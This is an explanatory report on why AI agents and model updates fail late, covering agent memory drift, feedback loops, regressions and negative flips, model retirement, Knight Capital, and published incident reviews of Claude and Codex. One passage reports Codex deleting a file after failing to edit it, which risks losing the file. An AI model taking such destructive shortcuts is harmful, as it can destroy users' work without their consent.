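For *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) let agents build up memories while working on 180 tasks in version 15 of GitLab, a website for managing software projects. They then moved the tasks to versions 16 and 18 and compared agents that kept their old memories with agents that started fresh. On version 18, an agent using one existing memory method completed 88 tasks when it started fresh and 62 with its old memories. With a second method, the agent completed 90 and 70. Fresh agents did better on the newer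 versions than on version 15, so GitLab's redesign had not made the tasks harder. The old memories caused the lower scores, apparently because they included details such as the identifiers of particular buttons.

The researchers' own method stores each step as a plain description, often with code and checks to run before and after it. If a check fails, the agent goes back to the description. The agent completed 110 tasks when it started fresh and 111 when it started with its old memory.

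*REBASE* (Wu, Huang and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar reversal on phones. The agent could replay action sequences recorded in nine Android apps. After an app update, it succeeded 37.6% of the time with old recordings and 47.7% with none. Recordings made on the new version raised success by 45.6 points. In 62.2% of the runs through a broken step, the agent still found something that matched the recording, pressed it, and did not notice the problem until three steps later.

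Wu and colleagues chose releases that had changed something along a recorded path, so their results do not show how often updates cause damage. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) argues that a change in the environment harms a stored skill only if it breaks an assumption the skill depends on. Such cases also make the fresh-copy test harder to interpret. A copy without the old recordings does better, which suggests an accumulating fault, but an external app update triggered the problem.

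### Newer facts and harder requests

A model's built-in knowledge ends at its training cutoff. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) found that accuracy fell on questions written after a model's release, especially for smaller models. An agent can avoid many such errors by looking facts up, but only if it doesn't treat its built-in knowledge as current.

Users also change what they ask for. A bookkeeper who asked the assistant only to match invoices in January may trust it with a disputed bill by June. This is data drift, and it can raise the share of failures even though the agent is as good as ever at each kind of task. Direct evidence is scarce. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) notes that users' tasks, preferences and expertise shift over time but does not measure the effect, and Li and colleagues list changes in user behavior as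 a planned addition to their benchmark.

### When outputs come back as inputs

In a *feedback loop*, a system's outputs become its later inputs. For example, the assistant may check how it posted the last Marlow invoice before it posts a new one. If that entry was wrong, the assistant may repeat the error. Xiong and colleagues' agents copied errors from their memory stores, but here the errors are in the ledger, so clearing the assistant's memory would not remove them.

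Let e(t) be the share of wrong entries in month t. Suppose that the model gets a share b wrong by itself, and that copying adds a fraction g of the previous month's error rate:

e(t+1) = b + g·e(t)

Suppose the assistant's error rate each month is b, the rate of new errors, plus g times the previous month's rate, because it copies errors from the ledger. If g is below 1, the error rate settles at b/(1 − g), which is 2% when b = 1% and g = 0.5. If an update leaves b at 1% but raises g to 0.9, because the new model follows precedent more closely, the rate will eventually reach 10%, but it is only 1% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8% in the first month and 5.7% in the sixth. A test with a correct ledger would show an error rate of 1% for both models, because there would be no errors to copy. Checking whether new entries agree with old ones wouldn't help either, since the copied errors do agree. The bookkeeper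 can break the loop by correcting the ledger before the assistant reads it again.

El Hattami and colleagues tested a loop that runs through memory. Their agents repeated 812 web tasks in five rounds, with different wording and starting pages each time, and kept their memory between rounds. The success rates of existing methods fell by 4.6 to 7.0 percentage points. The researchers' own method, which tests a stored procedure before accepting it, improved from 53.7% to 55.7%. They reset the websites for each task, so the experiment could not reveal loops that run through the environment.

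### An update and a drift that are harmful only together

Suppose the model that reads 99% of PDFs and 80% of photos correctly is the one that the wholesaler's vendor installs in March. The old model read 98% of both correctly. Photos make up 2% of invoices in January and 40% in June. The accuracies are:

| | January's invoices | June's invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| New model | 98.6% | 91.4% |

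The update slightly improves performance on January's invoices, and the arrival of photos makes no difference to the old model's performance. Performance drops only when the two changes are combined. The interaction is the update's effect in June minus its effect in January: (91.4 − 98.0) − (98.6 − 98.0) = −7.2 percentage points.

A release test on 200 January invoices would include about four photos. On average, the new model would misread three of the 200 invoices and the old model four, so the update would pass. If an engineer repeats the test in June, the update will pass again. The engineer may then blame the photos rather than the update, although the old model would have read them.

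The update was an improvement until photos became common, but another engineer who runs only June's invoices through both models might see the gap of 6.6 points and conclude that the update has been damaging the ledger since March. People can also blame an update for unrelated drift. If Marlow ends its discount a week after the release, underpayments begin soon after the update, but the old model would have made them too. The vendor needs all four cells of the table to tell these cases apart, so it has to keep the old model and a sample of the old inputs.

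In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured an interaction of this kind. They built a wiki, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web, and kept the content and tasks the same across designs. They then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-3 4B, on successful runs in the oldest design. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model completed.

| | Oldest design | Modern design |
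|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 22.0 | 18.8 |
| After fine-tuning on the oldest design | 23.0 | 9.7 |

A test on the oldest design would have shown a small gain, while success on the modern design fell by almost half. These designs differ much more than a website does before and after a typical redesign, and the drop was smaller on designs closer to the oldest. The training method may also matter. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) found that agents trained to imitate examples relied increasingly on exact tool names as training went on, while reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, left agents more robust.

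The interaction can be avoided. When Ishmam and Marino trained the same model on five of the designs, it completed 30% to 32% of tasks on each of the five and 29.7% on the sixth, which was left out of training.

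## Older systems built around the previous model's behavior

An update can also cause a late failure even when the new model does its job properly. Suppose the model that the wholesaler's vendor installs on March 2 pays every invoice correctly but words its ledger comments differently. The old model always wrote "discount applied" beside a discounted payment. Nobody had asked it to, but the company's accountant noticed the phrase and wrote a script that searches for it at the end of each month and adds up the savings. The new model writes "2% taken for prompt payment" instead, so on March 31 the script reports savings of zero.

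The onset delay is 29 days. The fault is dormant, because the script would have failed on the new comments on any day someone ran it.

### Behavior that nobody promised

Software engineers know this problem as Hyrum's law: once an interface has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever the documentation promises. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (Sculley et al., 2015) uses the term *undeclared consumers* for systems that use a model's output without its operators' knowledge. The accountant's script is one, and the vendor can't test it before a release because the vendor doesn't know it exists.

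Prompts depend on unpromised behavior when they leave out requirements that the model already meets. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements, such as reminding a traveler about visas, for three tasks. They put half of each task's requirements in a prompt and checked whether the model also met the other half. In 41.1% of cases, it met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so a developer would have seen no reason to write it down. But when the researchers switched between versions of GPT-4o or Llama 3, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. An update from one 2024 version of GPT-4o to another made the model 48% less likely to write skimmable text.

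Parsers, which extract data from a model's replies, depend on the exact format of those replies. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports a test of the upgrade from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of instruction-following tasks. The score fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring, but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored small differences in format. A strict parser would therefore reject more replies after the upgrade, even though a person reading them would hardly notice the change.

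A score threshold depends on how the model assigning the scores uses the scale. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had models grade search results from 0 to 3 and kept the prompts fixed while they changed the model. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. A company that keeps every document graded 2 or higher would therefore keep a different set after the update.

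Users also adapt to a model by learning what it can do and how to cope with its mistakes, as Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSCLE*, a paper from Apple and the University of California, San Diego. The bookkeeper may know that the old model misreads handwritten invoices and check all of those. If the new model reads handwriting well but skips the last page of long invoices, it may make fewer errors overall while more of them reach the ledger. For this reason, Echterhoff and colleagues also count changes from one wrong answer to another.

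Harnesses contain similar adaptations, such as the context resets that Anthropic added for one Claude model but didn't need for the next. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that a new model version can make the whole system better or worse even when the team has changed nothing, and that workarounds for the old model's weaknesses can become redundant. According to *Build or Adopt?* (2026), a study of software-testing agents at Volvo, a new model may split up a request differently, declare a task finished sooner or later, or repeat an action that its predecessor performed once.

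### Why the break can come late

The new model's behavior differs from the first day, but nothing goes wrong until something that relies on the old behavior runs. The invoice assistant could have several such dependents:

| What relies on the old model | What the new model does | When the fault appears |
|---|---|---|
| A month-end script looks for "discount applied" | Uses other words | March 31 |
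| Code for supplier refunds expects a minus sign | Puts negative amounts in parentheses | At the next refund |
| A rule sends entries to the bookkeeper if the model is less than 90% sure | Reports more than 90% for nearly everything | At the first doubtful invoice |
| The bookkeeper works from the assistant's log when the system is down | Abbreviates suppliers' names | At the next outage |

A two-week trial that began on March 2 would have ended before the script ran. If one invoice in 500 involves a refund and the assistant handles 30 invoices a day, the refund code runs about every 17 days on average. The manual fallback may not run for a year, and when it does, the bookkeeper will already be dealing with another problem.

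Unstated requirements that apply only under certain conditions carry a similar risk. Yang and colleagues found that models reliably met 22.9% of these without being told, compared with 41.1% of unstated requirements in general. Trials are also less likely to reveal these failures, since testing a travel assistant only on domestic trips won't show whether it handles visas correctly.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

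An old component can also be harmless until an update activates it. Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million this way in about 45 minutes. No AI model was involved, but *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, documents the mechanism unusually well.

Knight's order router received customers' orders and split each one into smaller orders for the exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded so that it could stop when an order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything called Power Peg, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

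In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. To mark the orders that should use the new code, Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. It began installing the code on July 27, a few servers at a time, and meant to delete Power Peg in the process. A technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work, so the flag would still switch on Power Peg on that server.

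On August 1, customers' orders arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

The fault appeared five days after the installation began and seven years after the change that made Power Peg dangerous. Installing the code in stages gave no protection, as in Google's 2025 outage, because the triggering condition did not occur during the rollout. An internal system did give a warning, sending staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

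Knight's attempt to undo the update made the losses worse. Its engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, but orders with the flag kept coming, and those servers began to run Power Peg too. Rolling back is safe only if the old version can handle the current inputs. An agent's old model, restored after a month, would likewise have to handle notes, and perhaps scripts, that people and software had since adapted to its successor.

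The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss and a retest in 2005 could have exposed the broken counter. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, the first the SEC had brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

### Counting what an update breaks

Average scores can hide the cases that an update breaks. A *negative flip* is a case that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. For N test cases, the *negative flip rate* is

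NFR = (cases where the old model is right and the new one is wrong) / N

Suppose the old model solves 800 of 1,000 tasks and the new one solves 850:

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 750 | 50 | 800 |
| Old model wrong | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 850 | 150 | 1,000 |

The score rises by five points, yet 50 tasks that used to work now fail. Dividing by all 1,000 tasks gives a negative flip rate of 5%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides instead by the 800 tasks that the old model solved, which gives 6.25%. Published rates are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

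Total scores of 800 and 850 are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 150 negative flips. If the new model's 150 errors were spread at random over the tasks, about 120 of them would fall on tasks that used to work. A count of 50 means the new model has kept most of what its predecessor could do, but people who rely on those 50 tasks will see only that they now fail.

*(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) is an early study of this problem in commercial language models. It tested five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family on identifying toxic comments, using four prompts and two datasets. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update, and 10.9% of individual answers went from right to wrong. Even when accuracy rose, at least one answer nearly always went from right to wrong. The best prompt for one version was often not the best for the next. In 63.8%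 of the regressions, the model gave the same answer in all 20 repeated runs, so checking only the cases where its answers varied would have missed most of them.

Those models are long out of use, but recent ones show the same pattern. Xu and Wu asked three GPT models 900 questions, 50 times each. They counted a question as improved or regressed only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

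| Upgrade | Type of question | Change in average score (points) | Questions improved | Questions regressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Specialist knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Specialist knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
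| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

After every upgrade, the new model missed some questions that the old one had answered correctly and correctly answered some that the old one had missed. These changes would probably be less common in routine work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which these models often succeed only some of the time.

Repeating the runs helped separate real regressions from chance. If both models solve a task 90% of the time, a single run of each will show a negative flip in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of cases, even though nothing has changed. When Xu and Wu drew one run per model at random from their data, they found 175 negative flips across all comparisons, but only 87 were real regressions. The single runs also missed 115 of the 202 real regressions.

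### Moving prompts and agents to newer models

Companies that have moved real products to a new model report different amounts of trouble. Tursio, whose software turns plain-English questions into database queries, had to move twice in about a year. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI gave a year's notice before retiring the original model, GPT-4-32k, but only three months' notice before retiring its replacement, GPT-4.5-preview. Tursio's old prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview and 98% with GPT-4.1.

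Some failures came from unstated rules that the old model had inferred. GPT-4.1 left out the instruction to sort by date when asked for a trend "over time". GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks such as "could not find" to its output, which the parser could not handle. The engineers rewrote the prompts with explicit rules for format and implied conditions, and GPT-4.1 then passed all the tests. Since they revised the prompts until the tests passed, that result does not show how well the prompts would work on new questions. Tursio also built a separate set of 110 questions from customers' past use to help with future model changes.

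Verint, which sells customer-service software, had less trouble replacing its model. Its question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku until that model neared retirement. Casey, Roberts and colleagues tried the existing prompt on eleven other models (*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, 2026). They rejected two that could not reliably produce the XML format the product required, and fixed the same problem in a third, Qwen3-32B, by adding examples to the prompt. Qwen3-32B then gave more correct answers than the old model on both main test sets, by an estimated 6 and 10 percentage points, and Verint chose it as the main replacement. For another of the new models, they rewrote the prompt by hand and with automatic tools, but no version was clearly better than the original.

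The contrast may come from the prompts. Verint's already specified the source material and the output format, while Tursio's relied more on the model to infer what they left out. But Verint's results may also look better because the company compared average correctness, which could have risen even if the system stopped answering some customers' questions correctly.

Specialized agents seem to be at greater risk than general ones. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a research assistant, cites a benchmark in which a newer model slightly improved a general-purpose agent but made several specialized agents worse. The researchers' own system needed no harness changes for a new model from the same family, but it did for one from a different family. They advise checking every component that reads the model's output, including the program that scores its answers, before trusting any test result.

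Replacing a model that grades other models' work requires the same care. Yu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often than version 3.1 did, but misjudged 5.7% of the cases the older version had judged correctly. If a company replaces its grader and its agent at the same time, it cannot tell which one caused a change in scores.

### Training for compatibility

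A developer can train a new model to keep its predecessor's correct answers. MUSCLE, a method by Echterhoff and colleagues, does this for models adapted to a particular task by adding an *adapter*, here a small set of extra weights, to the new model. When the adapted model predicts a piece of text correctly, training moves its probabilities toward the ordinary new model's; otherwise, training moves them toward the old model's.

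The ordinary update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy on a test of everyday language understanding only from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of the answers went from right to wrong. MUSCLE cut that share to 6.1%, a reduction of about 40%, and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Part of the reduction came from making fewer errors overall, since the total error rate fell by about a quarter.

The method helped much less when the new model was far better than the old one. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, it reduced negative flips by 5% or less on three tests. On one of these, a mathematics test, it also lowered accuracy from 30% to 27%. Echterhoff and colleagues did not test updates that change the model's vocabulary, as the move from Llama 2 to Llama 3 did. They also warn that a new model could inherit the old one's biases.

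Later work extends the idea, but the basic trade-off remains. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) tries to keep a classifier's confident, correct answers from becoming borderline when it learns new categories. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) teaches a model to decline unanswerable questions while limiting how many correct answers it gives up. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) addresses the reverse problem. It trains a model with many versions of its harness so that the model learns to read the current setup instead of memorizing one.

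All these methods require someone to train or calibrate a model, and compatibility training can preserve only behavior that appears in its data. The wholesaler's vendor cannot retrain a commercial model, and no provider would have the accountant's phrase in its training data. Sheng and Lu tried sending risky cases back to the old model instead. In their tests of small open-weight models, the new model's confidence was the best warning of a flip on multiple-choice questions, while differences between the two models' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and code, and no signal worked best everywhere. The operator also needs access to the models' internal numbers and has to keep the old model running.

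### Keeping the old version

*Pinning* means naming an exact model version so that the provider does not switch it automatically. It takes almost no effort at first and protects even dependent systems that nobody knows about. But the provider can still change its serving software, and the operator misses the improvements in newer versions. With a commercial model, pinning also ends when the provider retires the version. An operator can keep an open-weight model indefinitely, but then has to run it or pay someone else to.

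Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, compared providers' policies. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and as little as two weeks for previews, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days for its public models. Kim then searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model, and estimates that developers made 82% of them after the shutdown date. The paper's abstract says that these applications had already started failing, but of the late changes Kim examined by hand, 40% were repairs to a working product, 45% were planned changes with no mention of a failure, and the rest were cleanup. Repairs after a shutdown made up roughly a third of all replacements.

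Longer notice seems to reduce late changes. For three Anthropic models retired with 60 to 76 days' notice, 86% to 98% of the changes came late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI service retired with a year's notice. That service required developers to rewrite code, which may have made them plan ahead. An OpenAI preview model with six months' notice still had 97% late changes, so notice is not the only factor. The study covers only public code whose change descriptions name the retired model, and private companies may be better prepared.

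Retiring a model normally causes an immediate error, but software can hide the error and delay its detection. In about 8% of the genuine moves that Kim's coders checked, the program had caught the error and carried on. One application that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The forced change can then cause other faults that appear later, because few developers seem to check the replacement carefully. Only 4.5% of the descriptions mentioned an evaluation or a regression test.

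Skipping a version is not necessarily worse than following every release. In Xu and Wu's mathematics test, 6.0% of the questions regressed in the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and 15.0% in the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. In a direct move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, only 5.0% regressed, because some of the changes cancelled out. The test covered only one product line and 100 questions, but it suggests that postponed changes do not simply add up.

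For a company that buys its model, pinning the old version is more practical, as long as the company uses the time to find out what depends on that version. The vendor could ask the wholesaler which reports and scripts read the ledger, and record each discount in a separate field so the accountant no longer has to search for a phrase. Writing every expectation into the prompt is a poor substitute. Yang and colleagues found that models followed stated requirements up to 19% less well as the list grew. Prompts that spelled out only the requirements a model tended to miss worked better, but someone has to select those requirements again for each new model.

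## Incidents at AI companies, with onset separated from detection

Several times since 2025, users complained that an AI company's model or agent had become worse, and the company later published an explanation with dates. Those dates can help determine whether each fault began late or people only recognized it late.

Companies choose which incidents to explain. In the blog post *Anthropic*, Willison (2025) quotes the company's statement that it does not "typically share this level of technical detail" but made an exception because of the scope and complexity of the problems. The public record therefore overrepresents faults that many customers noticed and engineers eventually solved. Nobody would probably publish a report about a new model that gradually degraded a single customer's notes.

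### Three overlapping faults in Claude, August and September 2025

When users complained in 2024 that Claude 3 had declined since its launch, Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same frozen model file and ran the same software. He added, in a comment that Willison reproduced, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen." This argument assumes identical software as well as frozen weights, and in August 2025 the assumption about software failed. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces that summer's complaints to three faults in the systems that serve Claude. All three were active between August 26 and September 2.

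On August 5, the software that assigns requests to servers began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to machines configured for an upcoming context window of 1 million tokens. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The share of misrouted requests then rose to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Engineers corrected the routing on September 4.

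The onset was immediate, because requests went to the wrong servers from the first day. Some users complained in early August, but Anthropic explains that these reports looked like ordinary variation in feedback. The company began to investigate only in late August, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

The two changes did most of their harm in combination. The routing error alone affected less than 1% of requests, and the load-balancing change would presumably have been harmless with correct routing. An engineer who had responded to the complaints by undoing the latest change could have cut misrouting from 16% to 0.8% and believed the problem was solved.

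The routing was also "sticky": after one request went to the wrong server, the user's next messages tended to go there too. Suppose every session has 50 requests and 0.8% of all requests are misrouted. If each request were routed independently, about a third of sessions would include a misrouted request, usually just one. If the routing were perfectly sticky, one session in 125 would go entirely to the wrong servers. The average is the same, but stickiness concentrates the problem in a few sessions, so most users would see nothing that matched the complaints. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message during the incident. On Amazon's cloud service, which also sells access to Claude, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never exceeded 0.18%.

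Another fault began on August 25 with a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and syntax errors in code. These symptoms were easier to recognize than a general decline. According to an Anthropic notice included in Willison (2025), *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, posted on August 30, Opus 4.1 gave degraded answers for 56.5 hours, until a rollback on August 28. The dates match this fault. But Sonnet 4 had the same fault until September 2, and the routing error peaked the day after the post. Customers who read the notice could easily have thought it explained all the problems, when it correctly explained only one.

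The remaining fault had existed for months before it did any harm. The serving software chooses each token from a list of the most probable candidates. For speed, Anthropic built this list with an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable tokens. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method dropped the most probable token.

A workaround had been hiding the defect in the approximate method. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024 after noticing that the most probable token sometimes disappeared. They traced the disappearance to a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. On August 26, 2025, they rewrote the code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause of the disappearance. The defect then began to affect customers.

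The onset came immediately after the August rewrite, but at least eight months after the defect appeared, since it was already present in December 2024. As with Knight Capital's abandoned trading code, an update activated a dormant fault, and engineers who reviewed only the new code had little chance of seeing it.

The compiler fault, which Anthropic named after the program that translates code for the chips, was also the hardest to diagnose. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Anthropic undid the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on September 4. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it told customers on September 9 that it had resolved this fault and the routing error. On September 12, 17 days after the rewrite, it found that Opus 3 had the fault too. It also undid the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution,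 though it never reproduced the fault there.

The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, since the code Anthropic published to demonstrate the bug only prints results for a person to read. A test comparing the approximate method with an exact one would have taken little work, but it would have caught the bug only if it used a batch size that triggered it, and perhaps only with the debugging tools off.

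Anthropic's evaluations missed all three faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes one wrong character may see an error message and correct it, so its final score stays the same but the user waits longer. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on August 29, the company had no clear way to connect them with that day's change to load balancing.

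Anthropic's repair was itself a small update, which replaced the approximate method with an exact but slightly less efficient one. The company warned that some customers might need to readjust top-p, a setting that limits the model's choice to the most probable tokens, because the exact method can treat borderline tokens differently.

### A slow decline without a single cause: Codex, autumn 2025

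*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a similar wave of complaints about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The complaints increased around the launch of a new model, GPT-5-Codex, on September 15, 2025. The team saw no immediate sign of trouble in its own use of the product or in its main metrics. It announced an investigation on October 24, and for the following week a group of engineers worked full-time on proposing and testing explanations.

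They found no single large fault. The explanation closest to a late onset is compaction. Earlier experiments had shown that compaction makes agents lose information and rules. The share of Codex sessions that used compaction had been rising, and evaluations confirmed that Codex performed worse the more often it compacted within one session.

As with the photographed invoices, average performance can fall while performance on each kind of session stays the same. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of sessions without compaction and 65% of sessions with it. If the share of compacted sessions rises from 10% to 30%, the overall success rate falls from 78.5% to 75.5%. A company may not notice a three-point drop in its metrics, but a user who has moved from short conversations to ones long enough to be compacted sees a drop of 15 points.

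These numbers are invented, and the real ones are not public. Tibo does not say how much the use of compaction rose or how much each compaction reduced performance. The number of turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady for several weeks, so longer conversations cannot easily explain a recent rise in compaction. Part of the explanation may be that users had connected Codex to more tools, whose descriptions take up room in the context window. The onset was probably gradual, but OpenAI did not publish enough to date it.

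The investigators found several smaller problems. They ran evaluations on each type of hardware and built statistical models that used hardware, among other inputs, to predict whether users would keep using Codex from hour to hour. Both methods pointed to slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed. The evaluations are the stronger evidence because people stop using a tool for many reasons. A separate bug in how Codex chose tokens made it switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

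In some reports, the model failed to edit a file, then deleted it to write it again. This works unless something interrupts the agent between the two steps, in which case the file is lost. The behavior is a small dormant fault, and most tests would record the edit as a success.

The team also tested every version of the Codex program from 0.40 onward and every change to the prompts in the previous two months, and ruled out both as causes of a regression. It found two extra line breaks in the text describing the agent's tools and concluded that they were harmless. To make the search easier, it removed more than 60 feature flags and planned to remove another 80. Sixty independent on/off flags allow more than a billion billion combinations, too many to test.

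Some complaints may have had no technical cause, because people who have used an agent for a month give it harder work and are less forgiving of its mistakes. Investigators could not measure this effect, but they gave users' reports more weight than the company's metrics had given them. A new feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the exact machine that produced it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day.

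### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 had three known causes: a reduction in reasoning effort on March 4, faulty memory-saving code introduced on March 26, and a length limit added on April 16. They differ in whether the onset of the problem or its detection was delayed.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long in high mode that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results much faster, and the company judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and an easier way to change the setting, but most people stayed with the default. On April 7, after 34 days, it restored the higher effort and called the original choice a mistake.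 The company had known the symptom and its cause for most of that time, but only later decided that users minded the loss of intelligence more than the wait.

The March 26 code had a defect. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic's servers also keep recent conversations in a temporary cache to avoid processing the same text twice, but they discard it after a period of inactivity. A user who returns after a long break therefore has to wait and pay for the servers to process the whole conversation again. Engineers intended the code to reduce that wait and cost by deleting old reasoning once.

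Because the code repeated the deletion at every turn, the model kept only its latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, the code deleted the reasoning behind that step too. The model continued with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools. Each deletion also changed the conversation, so the cache could not be reused, and Anthropic believes this is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

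This is a dormant fault, since a fresh copy of the program fails in the same way if left idle for an hour. Across all users, the onset delay was close to zero, because somebody's session must have sat idle that long on the first day. For an individual user, the delay lasted until their first long break. An invoice assistant that worked every morning in one continuing session would have hit the fault on the second day.

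Anthropic's employees missed the fault at first, although they use Claude Code all day and take breaks that should have exposed it. Many of them ran an internal version with an unrelated experiment in how it queued messages, which made the fault harder to reproduce. A separate change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so even tests of the public version tended to pass. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They released the fix on April 10, 15 days after the change that introduced the fault.

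Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. With the related code repositories for context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one bug, and Anthropic does not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

The length limit shows how a change made for one model can hurt others. Opus 4.7 tends to write more than its predecessor, so engineers added a line to the system prompt before its release. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and the final reply to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and the line shipped with Opus 4.7 on April 16. It also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

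While investigating users' complaints about the earlier faults, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the new line lowered the results of both Opus models by 3%, a drop so small that it takes many test runs to distinguish from chance. They removed the line on April 20. The harm had begun on the line's first day in use and lasted four days. It might have lasted much longer without the complaints, because the tests Anthropic had chosen for the release did not detect it.

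From March 26 to April 7, users had both lower effort and the caching bug, and for the next three days they had only the bug. From April 10 to April 16, up-to-date copies of the program had none of the three problems, and then the length limit took effect. Anthropic had been investigating since early March, but because two of the problems overlapped and each change affected a different set of sessions, the result looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, much as it had the previous summer.

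In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that executives at first pointed to deliberate changes, listed in the public changelog, that reduced waiting and token use. Anthropic did not describe all three missteps until April 23. Some customers suspected that the company was rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that Claude Code's problems had specific technical causes. The dates are consistent with Anthropic's account, though outsiders cannot check it.

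Nolan also cites two outside measurements. The security company TrustedSec told Forbes that the quality of Claude's code had fallen by 47%, by a measure that combined defects, security problems and completed tasks, but Nolan gives no dates or sample for this figure. Veracode, which tests software security, found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, against 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These results compare different models and are almost the same, so they are hardly evidence that Claude Code declined in March.

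### An outside audit of Claude Code's logs

*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes one customer's records from four programming projects between January 30 and April 1, comprising 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls. The analysis became widely known through a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* attributes the complaint to Laurenzo, who holds that post at the chipmaker.

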